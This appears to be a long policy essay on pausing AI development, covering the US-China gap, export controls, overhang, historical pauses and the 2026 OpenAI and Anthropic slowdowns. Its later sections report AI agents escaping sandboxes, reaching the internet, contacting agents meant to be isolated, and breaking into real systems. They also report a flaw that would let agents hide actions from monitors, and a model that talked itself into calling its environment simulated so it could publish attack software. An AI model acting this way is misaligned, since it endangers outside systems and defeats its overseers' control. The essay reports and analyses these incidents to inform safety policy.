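| 80,000 Hours | Autumn 2026 | 6.5 months |

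Other researchers think the gap has almost disappeared. In April, Stanford's AI Index team wrote that it had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In October, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3%, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's newest model and 83.4 for Anthropic's on the LiveBench benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

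For anyone planning a pause, estimates of the gap between models are more useful in months than in percentages, because a small percentage can represent many months of work. At the end of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 on Epoch's index, less than 6% below Gemini 3 Pro, but the difference was 8.7 points, which take about seven and a half months to gain at the usual pace.

Those estimates also depend on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose a Chinese model scores between two American models released nine and five months before it. Matching it to the weaker one gives a gap of nine months, and matching it to the stronger one gives five. scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth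 line through each country's scores and compare the lines.

The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested in November that it could reach nine months. On another combined index, from Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. A recent change to the index's tests had slightly lowered Chinese scores, so not all of this difference is new.

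If the real gap is between four and nine months, American companies that want to stay ahead can count on a lead of only about four months. They would also have to restart early enough to finish their next models before China did.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make a slowdown harder to sustain. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have been only four months behind the best closed models, on average. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months rather than four, so either the frontier has recently moved faster or the two calculations measure the gap differently. Developers can't take back a model's weights once they release them, so a pause can prevent more capable models but can't stop people from using the ones they have already downloaded.

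### Using export controls to make the lead longer

Amodei and many others want to lengthen the American lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips. A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models or spend longer on each, and it can run fewer experiments. Nvidia's H100 chips have needed an American licence for export to China since 2022.

China makes AI chips too, but they are much weaker. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware. Training on Huawei chips has also been unreliable. In 2025, DeepSeek tried to train a new model on them, failed and had to delay the model's release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

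Chinese companies got around the export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted this too. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents a China-based company more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. A data centre that already has such chips may need a licence to start renting them out in this way. Operators already providing these services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

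The rule seems likely to delay some Chinese developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to a person familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot's next flagship might not appear until mid-2027. Another developer, Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the rule could push it into 2027.

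But these forecasts are anonymous, and the rule took effect only on 19 November. Zhipu was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that stopping distillation affects the later stages of training soonest, while limits on chips mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. The effects of the two measures are hard to separate, and either could lengthen the American lead.

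Earlier chip controls may have kept Chinese AI models from getting even closer to American ones, but they achieved less than their supporters might have hoped. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet Chinese models are only about six months behind.

Restrictions can also weaken American influence later. Chan expects the gap to widen at first but thinks Chinese developers could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions as they learn to use Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, export controls will buy less time, and an international pause will depend more on China's willingness to let others inspect its chip factories.

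A longer lead gives more time for safety only if someone is willing to use it by slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a trip to Washington where several people told her that the United States needed to get further ahead of China before it could comfortably slow down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. One way to get further ahead is to use AI to improve AI faster, which would bring dangerous systems closer. Supporters of export controls could answer her question by naming a lead, such as nine months, at which they would support slowing down.

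### Watching chips and watching research

A pause that included China would not have to end when China caught up. Its members would instead have to make sure that nobody was secretly continuing.

Inspectors could monitor chips more easily than research. Plan A would have them monitor the few chipmakers, and Carlsmith also points to ASML, which makes the extremely expensive machines that print the most advanced chips. A country can't easily hide these machines or quickly replace them.

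Inspectors could already check factories, power supplies and sales records, as in Plan A. The November rule adds another source, because American officials expect exporters to keep evidence of how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether a Chinese company owns the customer. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve that before sending the chips.

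These checks show where chips are and who is paying for them, but much less about what the chips are doing. Carlsmith mentions proposals for chips that would report their location, connect only to approved chips, or help prove what kind of training they did. Inspectors would need something like this to distinguish a company serving customers from one training a forbidden model. The necessary monitoring equipment isn't ready yet, as discussed in the section on Plan A.

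Existing rules also allow far more computing power than a strict halt would. The November limit of 750 H100s is nearly 50 times the 16 that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored. In about two weeks, a data centre just below the November limit could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the treaty would normally allow for one training run. Governments therefore couldn't enforce a halt merely by extending the export rule, which has a different purpose, to every country.

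Research is much harder to watch because a new method may begin as an idea, a few pages of mathematics and some code. Carlsmith thinks a government could still deter most people and companies inside its borders with a serious threat of prosecution, and governments already ban research into chemical and biological weapons. He is much less confident that one government could check whether another was complying. American inspectors might be able to tell that China wasn't building new data centres, but they couldn't easily rule out a secret government team working on better methods with hidden chips.

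Such a team is easier to stop because it needs to run experiments. Researchers usually have to train many models to find out whether an idea works, and that takes chips. Limits on computing power therefore slow both the final training run and the search for better methods, although they don't stop the search.

### How soon a hidden project could catch up

Suppose that the leading developers stop while a hidden project continues with 1/*k* of the computing power that the leader used. Suppose also that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of *g* every year. The hidden project matches the leader's last model when better methods have made up for its missing chips, which takes

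ln(*k*) / ln(*g*)

years. For example, if the project has a tenth of the leader's computing power and methods improve threefold a year, it catches up after 2.1 years.

The result depends heavily on how fast methods improve. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need 1.4 to 3.9 years to reach the same performance. In December 2025, Epoch AI published a higher estimate of about sixfold a year, and MIRI published one of 16- to 60-fold.

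| Yearly improvement in methods | Time to catch up with 1/10 of the computing power | With 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low) | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high) | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

These estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied how efficiently developers pretrained language models up to 2023. The later estimates use newer models' benchmark scores, so they also include post-training, which has recently produced large gains in reasoning. MIRI looked at how quickly it becomes cheaper to reach a capability level that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because a developer can copy known methods and sometimes distil the leader's model.

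The real race between the United States and China suggests that catching up can be very fast. If China has a sixteenth of America's computing power and is six and a half months behind, then chips and methods together must have improved 16-fold in that time, or about 170-fold a year. Even if each country's computing power tripled every year, methods would account for a factor of more than 50, close to the top of MIRI's range. This comparison exaggerates how quickly methods improve, because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, so the difference between individual training runs is probably smaller than 16-fold. Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad and learned from American models.

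Much of that help would disappear during a pause. Hidden researchers would have no new frontier models to distil, fewer published papers, less computing power and fewer colleagues. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly if a pause greatly reduces work on capabilities. If progress is half as fast, every time in the table doubles. But he warns that AI systems could accelerate research, and a hidden project could use the capable models that already exist.

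Three years might therefore be a reasonable guess for a hidden project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power, but one year and eight years are also possible. The pause could last longer if it began while the best models were still well short of dangerous. Suppose that, with present methods, a dangerous system needs ten times the computing power of the leader's last model. A project with a tenth of the leader's chips then has a hundredfold gap to close instead of a tenfold one, which doubles the time it needs. This is a reason to pause earlier than supporters of end time would like.

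Even a very thorough search might leave a hidden project with a useful number of chips. Plan A's inspectors miss 1.5% of the world's supply. If the leading company had used a tenth of the supply and one project controlled everything the inspectors missed, the project's disadvantage would be less than 7 to 1, compared with 67 to 1 if the leader had used every chip in the world. At a threefold improvement a year, the project would match the leader's last model in about 1.7 years. The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than ten years is for reaching superintelligence, which is much further away.

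The last column of the table also applies to MIRI's treaty, which lets unmonitored developers use up to a hundredth of the computing power allowed to monitored ones. Governments would have the four years mentioned earlier to tighten the limits at the slowest rate, but just over one year at the fastest.

### What builds up during a pause

Even if everyone obeys a pause, a jump in AI capabilities when it ends may erase some of the delay. During the pause, factories may keep making chips, companies may keep building data centres, and researchers may keep improving methods in small experiments. People in the field call the unused chips and methods an overhang.

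The new American rule may already have created a small reserve of unused computing power. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity because Chinese customers can no longer rent it as easily. If American officials grant enough licences, those customers could start using the chips again immediately.

A simple model shows how much of a delay an overhang can cancel. Suppose that, without a pause, developers use four times as much computing power every year and their methods improve threefold. Together, that is a twelvefold improvement. These are round numbers for illustration. If computing power grows by a factor of *c* and methods by a factor of *m* during a one-year pause, the delay that remains afterwards is

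1 − ln(*c* × *m*) / ln(12)

years.

| What continues during a one-year pause | Growth in computing power | Improvement in methods | Jump afterwards | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except large training runs | 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | None |
| Chip production, with research at half speed | 4-fold | 1.7-fold | 6.9-fold | Nearly 3 months |
| Limited chip production, with research at half speed | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.6-fold | About 7 months |
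| Nothing | None | None | None | 12 months |

When chip production continues but research slows to half speed, the jump equals about nine months of normal progress, or roughly 11 points on Epoch's index. That would be more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Society would have to adapt to it all at once, and safety researchers would have no intermediate models to learn from. This is why some participants in the 2023 debate thought a short pause could make things worse.

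But in this model, a pause never makes dangerous systems arrive earlier. Even if the overhang is complete, systems that developers would have built during the year arrive later, and those due after the pause arrive on their original date. A pause could bring systems forward only if it increased investment or research, for instance because companies expected a rush afterwards and prepared for it.

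The model also overstates how quickly a jump could happen. Developers would still need months for a large training run, and a system ten times bigger than anything they had built would bring new technical problems. Demand for chips might fall too, since companies buy many of them to train better models. But they also need chips to serve customers, and that business would continue during most proposed pauses. I don't expect falling demand to be enough without limits on production.

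Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting how many new chips factories make. In the table, this lengthens the remaining delay from under three months to about seven. MIRI's treaty would also restrict research into better chips and better methods. These limits would leave people with less computing power for everything else, including medical research and the alignment work that the pause is meant to help.

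They could also avoid a jump by ending the pause in stages. An overhang is most dangerous if everyone is allowed to use it on the same day. If a regulator let developers double their computing power, checked the resulting models and then allowed another doubling, researchers would still see the intermediate systems. Plan A's rising ceiling works this way for as long as the agreement holds.

### Whether governments would keep it going

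An agreement can also end because a new government doesn't want it. Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades, partly because political leadership changes. A pause that began in 2027 would face an American presidential election in November 2028.

A rough calculation shows why this matters more for long pauses. Suppose, for illustration, that each presidential election has a 25% chance of producing a president who withdraws. A ten-year agreement has to survive two or three elections, so its chance of lasting is between 42% and 56%. A thirty-year agreement has to survive seven or eight, which reduces its chance to between 10% and 13%. These figures exclude the risk that China leaves. The chance might be better in practice, because an agreement that has survived several presidents may have become normal.

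American chip policy has changed quickly even without a change of president. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse to license certain advanced chips for China. It had them consider each application separately and capped shipments of each product at half of what its maker sold for use in the United States. Ten months later, the bureau restricted renting chips abroad and withdrew a Biden-era chip export rule that it had already said it would not enforce.

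These changes concern trade, and a treaty to prevent human extinction might be more stable. But officials made all of them without a new law, which suggests that anyone who wants a slowdown to last should prefer legislation to agency rules or voluntary accords. A future Congress could repeal a law, but that would require a vote.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about political will than current policy might suggest, because he expects it to grow as AI changes people's lives and evidence of danger accumulates. He repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's dollars. The war shows that governments can make enormous efforts when they believe their survival depends on it. But it lasted six years, and people could see what they were fighting. A thirty-year halt would have to continue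 through long periods in which nothing seemed to be happening.

80,000 Hours reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. That is enough support to make a slowdown politically possible, but it is weak evidence about how long one would last. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may not want to stop it for ten years, and may change their mind if a pause puts them out of work or delays a treatment they need.

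Support could also decline because the pause was working. As Bostrom warned, people may stop listening when a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen. Governments would have a better chance of keeping public support if they regularly published evidence of what researchers had learned and stated what still had to happen before development could resume.

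## What was done with time already gained

Scientists, governments and AI companies have all paused work they thought was dangerous, so there is some record of how people use the time. These cases can be compared by how much time people gained, who controlled it, what they spent it on, what ended it, and what was measurably safer afterwards. The last is usually the hardest to establish, because people can spend a pause writing rules and fixing faults without measuring whether the danger fell.

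### Recombinant DNA in 1974 and 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a human gut bacterium. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Nobody could enforce the request, but Berg later recalled that everyone observed it.

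The moratorium lasted about seven months. It ended in February 1975, when some 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. For the riskier experiments, they wanted sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. They also agreed that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed rules in June 1976, almost two years after the letter.

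The scientists used the time well, partly because they had given themselves a manageable task. They had stopped only a few kinds of experiment, they knew when they would meet, and they wanted the meeting to set conditions for resuming work. They had also decided not to discuss biological weapons or the genetic alteration of people, which they could not have settled in four days.

Laboratories were better contained after the moratorium, but it may not have prevented any harm, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979. Biologists have since done a vast number of recombinant DNA experiments, and none is known to have caused an epidemic.

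The measurements that justified relaxing the rules came from several years of contained experiments, not from the seven months of waiting. That fits Carlsmith's idea of restrictions that continue after work resumes and change as evidence arrives. But the comparison with AI is weak in other ways. The biologists mostly worked with public money, and few had investors waiting for a product. A bacterium also can't recognise a safety test and behave differently during it, as an AI might.

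### The gain-of-function pause

In 2011, two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn how the virus might start a pandemic, but critics feared that it would escape in a laboratory accident and cause one. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days to allow time for discussion. The discussions took longer than expected, and the pause lasted a year.

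The US government paused its funding of gain-of-function research on 17 October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. The pause covered experiments that the government expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It lasted 38 months, more than five times as long as the moratorium on recombinant DNA.

Officials enforced the pause through federal grants, so they could only ask researchers without federal funding to stop voluntarily. The NIH initially halted 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them.

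The government spent the time deliberating. The National Academies held two public meetings, and the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific wrote a study of about a thousand pages on risks and benefits. A federal advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework 19 months later, and the pause ended the same day. Under the framework, a panel of officials would examine a risky proposal before the government funded it. The panel would ask whether the laboratory could do the work safely, whether the benefits justified the risk, and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

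The pause did not settle the argument. Gryphon's analysts could compare the risks of different experiments, but they had too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes to estimate how often accidents would infect someone. That estimate was one of the most important, and the pause ended without it. In the framework's first five years, the department reviewed only a handful of projects, and critics complained that too few reached the panel. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another funding pause while officials wrote a stricter policy.

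The contrast with Asilomar suggests that the length of a pause matters less than whether people have a task they can finish. At Asilomar, scientists who broadly agreed on the goal worked out how to contain their experiments. In the gain-of-function debate, people still disagreed after three years of meetings about whether the research was worth doing at all. An AI pause would involve both kinds of problem. Engineers can use a few months to secure a data centre, but governments may still disagree about acceptable risk after several years.

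### The six months after the 2023 letter

If developers had started the pause on the day the Future of Life Institute published its letter, the pause would have ended on 22 September 2023. No company agreed to stop, so nobody gained any time. The table compares the signatories' main requests with what had happened by that date.

| What the signatories wanted | Situation on 22 September 2023 |
|---|---|
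| A pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None. In May, Google said that it was training Gemini, its next large model |
| Shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts | Fifteen companies had promised the White House that outsiders would help test their models before release, but there was no shared standard to audit |
| Capable regulators for AI | The European Parliament had adopted its position on the AI Act, which was not yet law. The United States had no AI regulator |
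| Tracking of large amounts of computing power | No rule yet. President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs in October, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 |
| Clear liability for harm caused by AI | No new federal law in the United States |
| Public money for safety research | Britain had announced a taskforce with £100 million, which later became its AI Security Institute |

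While AI development continued, governments began several of the things the signatories had asked for. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because ChatGPT had already alarmed many politicians, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a separate statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

The period also supports the worry that a six-month pause might change little. In April 2023, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so it could have agreed to much of the pause without changing its plans. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

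Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, three days before the six months would have ended. It was the most direct attempt by a company to say in advance when it would stop. Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise in February 2026, less than two and a half years later.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

The two companies that have said the most about slowing down have both held back some work this year. Most of the dates below come from their own announcements. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks and developers reward it for good results.

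| Company | What it held back | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | February to June |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and its riskier RL environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October |
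| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November to January at the earliest |

Immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided for each type of work whether it could safely resume. On 7 August, it found that its then-unreleased model Astra might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level of its safety framework, and it stopped all Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading company had previously committed to slowing one of its models for this reason.

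OpenAI disclosed the two-week RL pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company used the time to strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run code, and to cut riskier work off from the internet. It also attacked its own systems to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring to all RL training and testing in which its more capable models had tools.

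The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to AI investigators, which examine what the model did and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the case looks like a serious breach, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they don't, they are expected to stop the work.

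This is a better use of time than a stop that changes nothing, because the monitoring continues after training restarts. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. This is an example of the alignment tax mentioned at the beginning, and a company under pressure from rivals could later decide to drop the monitoring.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during the August pause. Altman still expected new models soon but said the pause would affect later releases. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

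The new precautions had been in place for only a few weeks when another model got out. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed RL training and internal use of the models on 1 October.

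During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, which let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

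One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers released corrected versions after OpenAI reported the flaw, so one company's short pause also made other people's systems slightly safer.

The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. At the recent rate, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index rises by about one point in that time, and OpenAI probably lost less progress than that because some of its other work continued. The delay was tiny, and most of the benefit came from the repairs, which OpenAI might have postponed if it had kept training.

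### Anthropic before November

In mid-August, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the company's response to a series of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

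Anthropic then resumed testing with stricter rules for the outside firms that run its tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company had lent 150 product engineers to security work and planned an independent review with METR.

Anthropic did not notice the problem for months. The earliest incident happened in April, and the Office of Rep. Casar points out in a letter that the company began reviewing its test records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. So the discovery owed more to OpenAI's disclosure than to any slowdown by Anthropic. In one incident, the Mythos 5 model recognised that publishing a piece of software would be an attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that the environment was simulated and published it.

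The delay to Mythos was much longer. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches, a critical blog about the technology industry. If so, this was a case of a company giving up part of its lead. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that several of Anthropic's choices, including this one, involved significant sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them.

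Holding back a release does less to slow AI than holding back training. Customers and attackers have to wait, and rivals can't learn from the model's answers, but the developer can still use the model to build the next one. Tech Trenches cites Anthropic's own estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. That increase happened largely while the public was waiting for Mythos, so Anthropic's research clearly continued during the delay, though the estimate doesn't show how much Mythos contributed.

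The delay did not fully succeed even at keeping a dangerous model from people who might misuse it. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April.

### Anthropic's delay from November to January

The six-week delay moves the start of pretraining from November to January. Anthropic wants to use the time to make its models behave more reliably and to protect their weights, the internal numbers a thief would need to copy the models.

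Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. In six weeks, 100 people do about 11.5 person-years of work, while the world's estimated 600 technical safety researchers do about 69. The extra work is useful, though many of the 100 may do computer security, not alignment. One hundred people are less than 2% of Anthropic's workforce, which Zvi puts at about 5,300 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

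Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Amodei gave this figure on the day he announced the delay, which could have begun at most a few weeks earlier, so much of the work may have happened without the delay.

Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic has postponed the general release of some advanced models because they didn't meet its standards, and has limited internal use of one model while it runs more tests. But it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers still got new products.

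Models can also still improve through later training stages while pretraining is delayed. Most of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from those stages, and Anthropic has not announced that it will stop them. OpenAI instead paused RL in August and September. Neither company has said it stopped both kinds of training at once.

Anthropic's other new restriction, the 14-day rule, applies after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but researchers may use it immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

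The exemption will be hard to apply. Suppose a safety researcher asks the new model to speed up the software that runs experiments, and the team building the next model uses the same software. The work starts as safety research but also becomes capabilities research once the other team benefits. Amodei suggests an evaluator inside the company could judge such cases. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days, record which projects used the new model, or publish the record.

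Anthropic will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January, but it has not published a test that the work must pass. The company sets the standard, judges whether it has met it, and gains financially from deciding that it has. At Asilomar, the scientists who wanted to resume their research also helped decide the conditions, but they did so in front of journalists, and a government agency then wrote the rules.

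### Whether anyone outside can check

The most basic criticism is that outsiders cannot confirm the delay happened, because they never saw the original schedule and will not see pretraining begin. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both dates. Moving the start from November to January could mean a delay of a little over six weeks or almost thirteen. If Anthropic could not have been ready before January anyway, there would be no delay at all.

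OpenAI faced the same doubts in August. It did not answer reporters who asked when its two-week slowdown had begun, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) described internet users who asked what evidence would let them verify the company's safety work. Some wondered whether AI companies would start citing safety when training runs were simply going badly, which outsiders would be unable to detect.

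The best evidence that Anthropic delayed something is its stock market filing (S-1) of 26 October. The company told investors there that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such a filing, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something.

If this was the same delay, as the blog assumes, Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei's essay. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic gave only security reasons in the filing, mainly to prevent theft of the model's weights and other intellectual property. By the end of November, the stated purpose also included alignment. Anthropic may have broadened its plans in between, or it may have told investors only the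 part that mattered most to them. Protecting the weights is good for safety, but a company would want to protect its most valuable property even if AI posed no danger.

Anthropic also warned investors that delays could postpone revenue and let competitors get ahead, which supports Amodei's claim that the company is making a sacrifice. The share price is weak evidence either way. WPXI reported that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day, and funds that track the index had to buy.

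In the same filing, according to Zvi, Anthropic treated pacing as a joint task for the whole industry. It also described "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI, as central to its business, and expected to lose to rivals if it failed to do this. The 14-day rule is a small exception to that plan. The rule would be easier to trust if outsiders could see that Anthropic followed it when a rival was about to release something better.

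### Whether the work made AI safer

Companies have mostly reported what they did during a pause, such as how many people they moved or how many faults they fixed. These figures measure effort, but judging whether a system is safer requires knowing how many serious faults remain. A system could still have ten serious faults or ten thousand after 18,000 repairs.

One way to estimate the remainder is to have two teams search separately. If one team finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and *c* faults appear on both lists, the total is roughly

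*a* × *b* / *c*

Suppose an outside team searched Anthropic's systems as they were before the repairs and found 500 faults. If 450 of them were among the company's 18,000, the total would be about 20,000, and the company would have missed about 2,000. If only 250 were, the total would be about 36,000, and the company would have found half. This method tends to underestimate the total because both teams miss the faults that are hardest to find. Neither company has published figures that would allow such an estimate.

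Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier this year and found several new vulnerabilities. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but The Straits Times reported on 23 October that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. By then, OpenAI had been training its frontier models again for three weeks.

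The September escape is a more direct test of the August work, and the result is mixed. The new controls were meant partly to keep a single security failure from opening a path to the internet, but a model still reached the internet within weeks. OpenAI did contain that incident, whereas in July its agents had broken into another company. Two weeks of repairs were not enough to prevent an escape, and one incident is too little evidence to show that the risk fell.

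There is even less evidence about alignment. Most of the repairs make it harder for a misbehaving model to do damage, but don't make it less likely to misbehave. OpenAI says it now trains its most capable models to be more honest and to exploit fewer loopholes, and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, though it has not said how strong. It also relies partly on reading the models' reasoning, and company officials acknowledged to Reuters that there were open questions about how well this works.

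Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release tests did not reveal that its models were misaligned badly enough to attack real systems. It has since added an evaluation that recreates the circumstances of the incidents by giving the model a hacking exercise with faulty settings and no permitted solution. If the company reported how often each new model attacked outside targets in that exercise, people could see whether alignment was improving. But a model could learn to pass this particular test, so researchers would also need tests that developers had not used in training.

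All the training pauses were short, and each company stopped alone, so the pauses reveal little about what researchers could do with several years or whether rivals would keep to a joint agreement. In the biological cases, people had longer and outsiders helped decide what should happen next, but only the Asilomar scientists finished what they had set out to do. Anthropic also expects the work to get harder, because it finds that more capable models are harder to monitor and to stop from exploiting loopholes in training. Repairs that are adequate in January may therefore not work for the model the company starts training then.
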